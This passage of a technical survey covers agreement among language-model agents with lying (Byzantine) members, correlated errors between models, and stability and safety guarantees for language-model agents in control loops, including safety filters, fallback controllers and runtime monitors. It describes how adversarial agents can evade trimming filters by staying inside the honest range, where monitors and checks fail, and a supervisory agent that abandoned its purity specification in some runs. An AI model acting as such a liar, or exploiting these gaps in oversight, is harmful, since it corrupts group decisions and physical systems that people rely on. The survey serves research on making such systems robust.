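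Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the general result, which dates from the 1980s. On a complete network, where everyone hears everyone, N agents can guarantee exact agreement despite B Byzantine members if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

They also need at least B + 1 rounds of messages. On other networks, cutting the network in two must also require removing more than 2B agents.

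A simple defence is trimming, in which each agent discards the B largest and B smallest values before averaging, where B is the maximum number of dishonest agents. Suppose B is 1, three honest agents hold 10, 12 and 14, and a dishonest agent sends 100. The plain mean is 34, but the mean after trimming is 13. Every value that remains after trimming is within the range of the honest values. If one were above that range, the B values discarded from the top would be too, so at least B + 1 agents would be dishonest, which is more than the maximum.

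The liar can also send 100 to one agent and 0 to another, who then compute 13 and 11. No message can push an agent's result outside the interval from 11 to 13, so the range of honest values shrinks from 4 to at most 2. The same calculation works for any three honest values, so the range at least halves in every round. But the guarantee covers only agreement, and this group can never reach the correct value if that value is 10.

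### Language-model agents on the same task

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents an easy version of the agreement problem. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, sees everyone's proposals and the reasons for them, and proposes again, for up to 50 rounds. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop. No agent prefers any particular number, so a program could solve the task after one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest number.

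A run reaches valid consensus if all honest agents finish on the same number and one of them started with it. In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, groups built on the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus 41.6 per cent of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that liars might be present reduced the larger model's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

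A group can fail by running out of time or by stopping without a valid common value. The difference matters because a group that times out can hand the decision to a person, whereas a corrupted value may go unnoticed. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, even one sharply reduced the success rate, but almost all the failures were timeouts. However, the attackers were told to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as success for them, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who want the group to choose a particular value. The attackers also had to send every agent the same message, which makes agreement easier than in the theorem's setting.

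Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming helps. They used 15 honest agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and removed the extreme values from the others' proposals before each agent saw them. The table gives the share of runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number. Temperature controls how random the model's output is.

| Temperature | No liars, untrimmed | 2 liars, untrimmed | 2 liars, trimmed | 4 liars, untrimmed | 4 liars, trimmed |
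|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

By the theorem, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven liars, so a suitable program would have succeeded where the untrimmed groups failed. The improvement from trimming is large, but each figure comes from ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 74 per cent. Part of the benefit is also unrelated to liars, since trimming six values from each end raised success from 60 to 100 per cent when there were none, perhaps because the agents then saw fewer stray numbers.

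These runs had a fixed length and counted any shared number as a success, so they did not measure timeouts or corruption. Trimming also does not give the agents the theorem's guarantee, because a model can still propose any number after reading the trimmed list. The lying agents pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas accept that a liar who stayed inside the honest range could evade it. A developer who needs the guarantee can have ordinary code compute the trimmed average and use the language model only to supply the starting value.

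### Filtering written answers

Written answers can't be ordered by size, so agents can't trim the largest and smallest as they can with numbers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead have each agent score its neighbours' answers with its own model. The agent discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. The researchers prove that if at most F of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine and the network is well enough connected, every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof does not show that high-scoring answers are correct.

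The tests used groups of seven or nine agents and measured whether the answers were correct, a stricter standard than agreement. In one test, four honest agents built on GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics alongside three that lied. The honest agents solved every problem before the discussion. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93 per cent with the filter, but 10 per cent with a rival method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, which the lying agents set to the maximum.

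Three liars among seven agents exceeds the classical bound. The filter could still work because agents can check a mathematical answer themselves, whereas they cannot tell whether an arbitrary number came from a liar. Even so, these honest agents would have done best without discussion. Discussion helped when agents differed in ability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with one liar present, two weak agents improved from 42–44 per cent to 55–60 per cent, and four stronger ones improved from 68 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent. The liars replayed poor answers from a weaker model, so Lee and colleagues did not test attackers that write answers designed to score well.

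### Newer models agree almost every time

Small groups of newer models rarely fail to converge. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), 1,241 of 1,244 three-agent groups converged. The models included Gemini 3.x.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) examines larger groups in which agents see how many others hold each opinion. It estimates β, which measures how strongly an agent's choice responds to the majority it sees. A small majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. For GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama, β falls below 1 as the group grows, so consensus breaks down beyond a certain group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 count the opinions perfectly, and the estimates show no such limit for them.

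Agents that agree readily may do so for poor reasons. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. After adjustments for people who never spoke or never submitted an answer, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did, and their consensus did not track accuracy.

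### Breakdown in working systems

Most agent teams divide up work, pass results along and check one another, as well as choosing an answer. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, but these rates come from models of the GPT-4o generation and are now more dated than the categories.

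*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to newer models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, best separates failed runs from successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, it occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures specific to agents that keep private memories and work for different owners, such as never finding out that another agent has the skill the task needs.

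*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, using open models with up to 120 billion parameters. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 per cent of debates in each group. But agents agreed too early in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. Many of these problems began in the second round, just after agents first saw each other's answers. The comparison does not prove that early agreement causes failure, because a question with a tempting wrong answer could produce both.

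A team's structure affects how errors spread, though one widely quotable figure overstates the effect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five structures on six benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and giving each structure the same total token budget.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
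|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator checking the others' work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification of 17.2 is an estimate, based on tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The separate agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 per cent, so the separate agents failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, amplification on its own had no significant effect on success.

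The kind of task mattered more. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator were 81 per cent more successful than a single agent, because the agents could research different parts of a question in parallel. In a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every team structure did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

### Agents without a fixed rule

The averaging theorem assumes that an agent moves to a point between its own opinion and its neighbours', that an exchange leaves the average opinion unchanged, and that only the network determines how much weight each neighbour gets. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested these assumptions in 73,080 exchanges, using eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent gave the probability that a claim was true, read a peer's estimate and answered again.

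All three assumptions failed. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of the new estimates fell outside the range between the two old ones. Some estimates do so even without a message from a peer, but after allowing for this, 4 to 38 per cent still fell outside. When the two opinions were far apart, agents moved away from the peer's opinion in 5 to 24 per cent of exchanges, which no weighted average can do. Wording also affected the outcome in simulated groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents, where the final average was 0.76 with neutral messages and 0.48 with assertive ones.

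A small bias in each exchange can determine a group's final belief. If every round raises the average belief by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, however its members are connected. In simulations of 10,000 agents, groups using four of the eight models came to believe false claims, and the network measure λ₂ explained almost none of the variation in the final average. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

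To detect this before deployment, Dhayalkar recommends showing pairs of agents each other's opinions on known falsehoods and measuring whether their average opinion rises. The test can miss the problem if it averages over too many situations. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the average drift on false claims was slightly downward, but groups of these models ended at 0.73 and 0.79. A developer should measure drift at the opinions the agents are likely to hold, in the message format they will use, and then run some small groups to the end. These results come from small models, and the measurement is hard to repeat on frontier models because their makers often do not fully disclose token probabilities.

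### Copies that err together

Voting improves accuracy if voters err independently. Three independent agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 97 per cent of the time. *POIROT* (2026) notes that this classical guarantee weakens when votes are positively correlated.

Suppose two agents accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept it as

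p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 4.2 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found this average correlation between models of the same family when they read the models' judgements from their internal activations. Between families the average was 0.26, but pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. When they read the activations another way, shared errors were slightly more common between families than within them. The accuracy of a second model can therefore matter more than who made it.

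Adding more voters soon stops helping. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the average of n votes is only as precise as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine frontier models carried about two votes' worth of information. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, at which even a hundred votes are worth fewer than 2.3.

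*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

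Shared errors also undermine the Byzantine bound, which limits how many members can be faulty. If ten copies of one model have the same blind spot, all ten are faulty at once on the questions it affects. Trimming then removes the few agents that disagree, which may be the only correct ones.

When a task needs every agent to be right, a team fails more often if its agents err independently than if they err together. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten agents were each right 96 per cent of the time, but all ten were right in only 68.9 per cent of trials, close to the 66.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If they had always erred together, the team would have succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

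One can check for correlated errors by giving the agents questions with known answers and counting how often two of them are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, independent errors would coincide at a rate of about p₁p₂. If they coincide much more often than that, the second agent is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests. The questions should resemble the real work, because two models' errors can be correlated in law but not in arithmetic.

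### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even a perfect agreement protocol guarantees only that the agents finish with the same answer and, in some versions, that an honest agent proposed it. That answer can still be wrong, because honest agents make mistakes. A developer can measure this risk by testing the agents on questions with known answers and calculating the share of unanimous answers that are wrong.

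Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for shared errors that needs no labels. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In their data, up to 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. Contradictions of this kind were enough to prove that at least 11 per cent were false.

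The test gives only a lower bound on the rate of shared error. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the test cannot distinguish them from correct answers. A model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, so the bound can be close to zero even when the real rate is high.

Finding such errors takes information from outside the group. When Pitre and colleagues let debating agents retrieve documents, failures on questions that require combining several facts fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

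## Putting a language-model agent inside a control loop

A language model's wrong answers do more damage when they control a machine. Engineers can prove that a learned controller is stable, but the proof covers one fixed controller, and a language-model agent may retune, swap or redesign the controller while the machine is running. These changes can make the loop unstable even if every available controller is stable on its own.

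### Two stable controllers, one unstable loop

Suppose a plant has two errors, x and y, and the agent can choose between two controllers. Under the first,

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y,

and under the second, x and y exchange roles. Each controller on its own brings both errors to zero. On the way, however, the first turns a small y into a large x, and the second turns a small x into a large y. If the agent switches every second, it always switches near the peak, and in the long run the errors grow 3.7-fold with each switch. If it switches every four seconds, they have time to die down, and each interval leaves 73 per cent of them. The border is at 3.58 seconds.

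Dwell time is the time between switches from one controller to another. Eslami and Yu warn that an agent which always picks whichever controller looks best at the moment may switch too often and destabilise the loop.

### Five levels of authority

Eslami and Yu rank agents by what they may change while the loop runs. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent may change | Example with the drone | What a proof must limit |
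|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Holds a fixed height with a fixed gain | Delay |
| 2 | The controller's parameters and its own memory | Raises the gain in windy weather | Speed of the changes |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool is in use | Switches from hovering to landing | Frequency of switching |
| 4 | How the components are connected | Adds a camera-based height estimator | Frequency of rewiring |
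| 5 | The goal and the design itself | Decides to inspect a roof and writes a controller for it | Speed of redesign |

The limits also accumulate with each level, so a level-5 agent needs all of them. A system can be fully autonomous at level 1. For example, an autopilot with fixed rules flies without help but never changes those rules.

### The stability budget

Give each controller its own Lyapunov function V, and suppose that V falls at a rate of at least γ while the agent changes nothing, so that dV/dt ≤ −γV. If the agent now adjusts parameters at a speed of at most ρ, V can rise because the parameters have moved. This adds at most L_θρV per second, where L_θ measures how sensitive V is to the parameters. Gradual redesign at a speed of at most η adds L_dηV in the same way, and a total delay of up to τ̄ adds βτ̄V. Between switches, therefore,

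dV/dt ≤ −λV, with λ = γ − L_θρ − L_dη − βτ̄.

A switch leaves the plant's state where it is, but the proof has to continue with the new controller's V, which may be up to ν times as large at the same state. If the agent switches once every τ seconds on average, the logarithm of V gains at most ln ν/τ per second. V still goes to zero if λ is greater than this. Rewiring adds a term of the same form, so the full condition is

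γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c,

where σ marks changes of controller and c marks rewiring. All the costs draw on the same decay rate, so an agent that waits longer for its tools has to switch less often.

In the two-controller example, V₁ = x² + 400y² and V₂ = 400x² + y² both decay at a rate of 1.5, and neither is ever more than 400 times the other. The condition therefore guarantees stability for dwell times above (ln 400)/1.5, or 4.0 seconds. If adaptation and delay reduced the decay rate by 0.5, to 1.0, the agent would have to wait 6.0 seconds between switches to keep the guarantee.

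Eslami and Yu's theorem for the full condition is flawed as stated. It requires V to be at least a constant times the squared size of everything that evolves, including the parameters, and also to decay towards zero while the parameters are fixed. These requirements can't both hold if a parameter is fixed at a nonzero value. The derivation above uses the bounds from their simpler theorem on adaptation and switching, in which V measures only the plant's state. It proves that the plant's state goes to zero and requires the parameters only to stay bounded.

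### Testing the condition

Eslami and Yu simulate a plant with two states, two controllers and delayed feedback. Each switch between controllers also counts as rewiring, so a single term covers both switching and rewiring. The simulation does not include redesign.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation speed, dwell time, delay | 0.15, 4.0 s, 0.03 s | 3.5, 0.4 s, 0.20 s |
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
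| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The first run converged and the second diverged. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the margin is a reliable early indicator of instability, but two runs are weak evidence for that. The stability condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a negative margin does not prove instability. If the agent in the two-controller example switches every 3.8 seconds, the margin is −0.08, yet the errors shrink by 15 per cent per interval.

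The constants also do not fit the simulated plant. The adapting parameter does not appear in the plant's equation, so the largest term subtracted in the unstable run's margin, 2.800, cannot have contributed to the divergence, though the margin would still be −1.862 without it. The decay rate of 0.609 is for the second controller without its delayed feedback. With that feedback included and the delay set to zero, the state decays at a rate of only 0.10. V depends on the square of the state, so it can fall up to twice as fast, but even a γ of 0.20 is less than the total of 0.392 subtracted from it in the stable run. The published margin therefore does not prove that the stable run had to converge, although it did.

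The simulated stability boundary raises the same doubt. Without delay or adaptation, the inequality with these constants implies stability for dwell times above 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu place the simulated boundary near 1.2 seconds in one passage and near 1.35 in another, and the second figure would contradict a valid guarantee. The inequality itself still holds, provided that its constants bound the loop.

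### Limits that ordinary code can enforce

These simulations did not use a language model, and Eslami and Yu accept that the constants may be hard to bound for one. Some of the constants are limits on the agent's behaviour, which ordinary code can enforce whatever the model writes. A rate limiter can cap the speed of parameter changes, a timer can block early switches, and a time-out can discard late answers. The remaining constants depend on the plant and the controllers, and an engineer can calculate them in advance if the agent has to choose from a fixed list of controllers and a fixed range of parameters.

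If a level-5 agent writes a new controller, that controller is not on that list. It needs its own Lyapunov function, which must be compared with the existing ones, before it may enter the loop. For the robot arm described earlier, training and verifying a Lyapunov function took 53 minutes, so an agent could not do this in the middle of a movement.

Eslami and Yu also show how to build the dwell time into the decision rule. The agent computes a score, switches to the first controller when the score rises to h, and switches to the second when it falls to −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. With the published constants, the stable run needs a dwell time of ln 2.2/(0.609 − 0.195), or 1.9 seconds, so for M = 1 the threshold h must exceed 0.95. The proof requires a score that varies smoothly with the state. A language model's output can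 reverse between calls, so a timer is safer, although it can keep a bad controller in place until the timer expires.

### A slow supervisor over a proven controller

Du and Chan keep the language model further from the plant. A fast, proven controller acts every few milliseconds, and the model revises the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the previous settings stay in force. The model's settings differ from the correct ones by an error δ. If the controller's command changes by at most L times any change in the settings, this error disturbs the command by at most L|δ|. Input-to-state stability then bounds the effect on the plant.

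For the drone, a target that is wrong by δ adds kδ to the commanded speed, so in the long run the height is wrong by at most |δ|. Old readings can also make the target wrong. Suppose the correct height drifts by 5 centimetres per second, and the model is called every 10 seconds and takes 3 seconds to answer. The current target can then be based on readings that are 13 seconds old, so it can be wrong by 65 centimetres even if the model makes no mistakes. If one call fails, the error can reach 1.15 metres.

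Du and Chan's result is a template rather than a theorem. Its most important requirement is a bound on δ, which nobody can yet provide in general. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its error rate cannot be read from its own probabilities. A measured error rate is valid only for situations like those in the test, but operators most need help during rare faults.

A probability per message also cannot support a guarantee about all future time. The drone's earlier guarantee allowed one bad message in 6,000. At one message every 10 seconds, that averages one bad message every 17 hours, and the assumption does not limit how bad that message can be.

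The template also treats the error as an external disturbance of limited size, which fits errors in the target better than errors in the gain. If the model misstates the gain by δ, the command changes by δx, which grows with the height error x, so no bound of the form L|δ| holds for every x. If the model sets k to −1 instead of 2, the drone accelerates away from its target.

Hard limits on the settings remove part of the problem. If the correct height is 10 metres and ordinary code rejects every target outside 9 to 11 metres, the target is guaranteed to be within a metre of correct, whichever model is used. However, the agent then cannot send the drone to 12 metres when it should. For gains, the permitted range must contain only stable values, and the agent must change the gains slowly enough to meet the stability budget. In *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor*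 (2025), language-model agents retune a real motor within such a range.

*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) limits the agents through the system's structure. Each agent is responsible for one controlled quantity, and fixed rules, such as taking the smaller of two proposed values, settle conflicts regardless of what the models write. The paper tests this on dairy barn ventilation in a four-day scenario. The rules ensure that the more important constraint takes priority, but they do not correct a bad proposal from the agent responsible for that constraint.

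### The guarantee that survives in each role

Du and Chan sort the uses of language models in control by how close the model comes to the plant.

| Use | What the model does | Guarantee that survives | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | Writes gains, code or specifications before operation | The full classical guarantee | A verifier that proves the finished design |
| Supervisory | Sets targets, limits or modes during operation | Stability of the inner controller | A bound on the model's error, or hard limits on its settings |
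| Direct | Issues the commands itself | None from the model | An external filter or backup |

The design-time guarantee requires a proof, but many projects rely on simulation instead. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to propose gains for PID controllers. These controllers are the standard industrial type and respond to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. A program kept a proposal only if the simulated response settled, overshot by less than 15 per cent and ended within 1 per cent of the target. The first proposals of two hosted models passed in 56.5 and 71.0 per cent of 200 cases. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for this task reached 94.0 per cent.

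Those checks reject bad proposals. One model, given examples that encouraged aggressive tuning, proposed gains that overshot by 46 per cent, and the program rejected them. Gains from DeepSeek-R1 in *When control meets large language models* (2026) overshot by about 20 per cent and would also have failed the checks. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) gives the model only the rough choice of which loop to emphasise and uses a numerical optimiser to refine the gains. But gains that pass in simulation may fail on a real plant, and Shou and colleagues leave sensor noise, actuator limits and model error for later work.

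A language-model supervisor can preserve stability and still make control worse. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and compared it with model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan ahead. When the column had to reach a new target under unusual conditions, the agent's accumulated error was, in its best cases, about a third of the conventional controller's. But its error was about ten times the conventional controller's when the column had to hold its target against disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends using the conventional controller by default and the agent only when targets need replanning.

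In *InstructMPC* (2025), a language model turns human instructions into predictions for the controller. The paper proves a regret bound of order √(T log T) for linear plants, but a performance guarantee like this does not prove stability.

Shou and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a language model failed to regulate a water tank when it controlled the tank directly. When the model instead supervised a controller by adjusting its gains, it improved the normal response but made irregular changes when a sensor drifted. A more capable model might control the tank well, but it would still have no guarantee of its own.

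### Safety filters

A safety filter passes the agent's command unchanged unless it would lead out of the safe set. Suppose dx/dt = u and x may be at most 1. Let h = 1 − x, which is positive inside the limit. The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −2h, which here means u ≤ 2(1 − x).

At x = 0.9 the largest permitted command is 0.2, so the filter cuts a command of 1 to 0.2. A command of −1 passes unchanged, as does a command of 1 when x is at most 0.5. Under this rule h never falls below h(0)e^(−2t), so if x starts below 1, it never reaches 1, whatever the agent commands. A function h that always leaves at least one permitted command is called a control barrier function, and it proves that the safe set is invariant.

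For a plant of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter picks the command closest to the agent's that satisfies

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A computer can solve this small problem at every step without knowing anything about the agent. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements.

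The proof assumes that the filter has an accurate model of the plant and an up-to-date reading of its state. If a steady push of 0.1 acts on the system in the example, x settles at 1.05, beyond the limit. Subtracting 0.1 from the permitted command restores the guarantee for pushes up to that size. Old readings can also let x exceed the limit. If the agent keeps commanding 1 and the reading is half a second old, x overshoots to 1.25. By the delay calculation used for the drone, the filter prevents overshoot only if the delay is at most 0.18 seconds.

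If the command sets the robot's acceleration instead of its speed, the filter needs a different barrier function, because dh/dt no longer contains the command and the rule above gives the filter nothing to adjust. The safe set then has to account for stopping distance. A robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop, so if it is 40 centimetres away, it can't brake in time to avoid a collision.

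Even a correct filter lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary of the safe set, which leaves no room for such errors. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) require the state to stay at least a prescribed distance from that boundary, and they calculate how large a disturbance this margin can absorb. The system they control is a small transformer, and their safe set is text that a classifier does not rate as toxic. The guarantee applies to the classifier's rating, which may differ from a reader's judgment.

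In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes the barrier function. Different functions for the same lane-keeping requirement produced overlapping trajectories in simulation, so the exact formula mattered little there. But having the model write the function makes it part of the trusted system. If it leaves out an obstacle, the filter will enforce the wrong safe set even when the filter works perfectly.

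### Fallback controllers

A system can also hand control to a proven backup instead of correcting single commands. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, the agent flies the drone until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple verified controller takes over. The handover must happen while the system is still in a state from which the backup provably succeeds. If the monitor reacts only when the braking robot is 40 centimetres from the wall, the backup cannot stop it in time.

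Handing control between the agent and its backup is also switching, so the dwell-time condition applies. With the two controllers from the opening example, a monitor that swapped them every second would make the errors grow without limit. The system should therefore return control to the agent only after the required dwell time has passed.

Rosenthal's fallback is the last target that passed a check. Before a new target takes effect, a program copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and tests nine constraints. If one fails, the old target stays. At one operating point, this reduced the largest accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77. However, the old target passed under earlier conditions, so a later disturbance can make it unsafe. The forecast also holds the present disturbance constant, so it doesn't account for one that grows during those 30 minutes.

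The check can also block good proposals. In a larger test, it intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, and one operating point became unusable even though the agent behaved well. The agent had abandoned its purity specification in 6 of 10 runs. The check limited the damage but did not correct this behavior. A one-line change to the prompt reduced that count to zero.

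Sometimes an agent has no good action to fall back on. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. Eleven independent safety functions could shut the plant down, and the agents could not override them, so their task was to make shutdowns unnecessary. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a shutdown. Three of the four language models reduced this to between 5 and 8 when another program checked their actions. In four scenarios in which the condenser lost cooling, an offline search found no single permitted action that would have prevented a shutdown.

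The kind of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops when the only check was whether the plant could execute the command, 7 when fixed rules defined which actions were admissible, and 15 when another language model judged the actions. Other schemes predicted an action's outcome with a simulator identical to the plant, which a real operator would not have.

### Checking certificates during operation

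A neural-network barrier function must be verified, and checking every state may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states that the system could soon enter. At each step, their monitor computes a set containing every state reachable within a lookahead time, given the limits on the commands, and verifies the barrier function on that set. If the check fails, a backup takes over. The agent can remain a black box. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) likewise protects robots controlled by language models by computing which states they can reach.

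The lookahead depends on the timing of the readings, the checks and the backup. Suppose readings arrive every ε seconds and each check takes less than ε. The result for a reading taken at time t is ready by t + ε and must remain valid until the next result, which may arrive as late as t + 2ε. If the backup then needs s seconds, the check must cover 2ε + s. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, readings every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds needs a lookahead of 0.7 seconds. It can travel 0.9 metres in that time, 0.4 before the brakes engage and 0.5 while stopping.

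Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Verifying the whole certificate in advance took 50 seconds for the smallest network and ran for over two hours without an answer for a larger one. Checking during operation took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found violations in that larger network.

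The number of warnings depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked. For the largest network, whose certificate is false, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A run without warnings therefore does not show that the certificate is valid elsewhere. A warning can also be a false alarm, because the enclosure includes states the system would never visit.

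The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, but the published times are averages. Checks can take longest near the edge of the safe set, where the monitor may have to examine many pieces of the network and the backup has the least time to act. The enclosure relies on a model of the plant, so an error in that model can invalidate the result, just as it can invalidate a proof completed in advance.

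## What testing can guarantee when there is no proof

The drone's guarantee depends on at most one in 6,000 of the language model's messages being wrong by more than 0.3 metres, a figure that comes from measurement. Tests can bound how often a system fails, with a stated confidence, if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below

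3/n.

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95 per cent, one failure in the n trials raises the 3 to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. To support the drone's figure, someone has to check 18,000 messages, or 50 hours of flight, and find no error above 0.3 metres.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. Showing that it fails less than once in a hundred million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure, which is 34,000 years for one system or 3.4 years for 10,000 copies running at once. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that requires the same 300 million hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter aviation requirement,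 a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

When a test reveals a failure, engineers repair the program, and the count of failure-free tests starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) shows how slowly reliability grows this way. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total test time rose almost 12-fold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to find.

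They also calculate what can be predicted from a test without failures. If all we know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, its chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000. Justifying a higher figure requires evidence from outside the test.

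Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that fast computers allow far longer simulated tests, but pointed out that doubts about the simulator and the program that marks the results then limit the confidence those tests can support. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the marking program overlooks the failures that matter, passed tests alone support at most 99 per cent confidence, however many there are.

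### Errors across many steps

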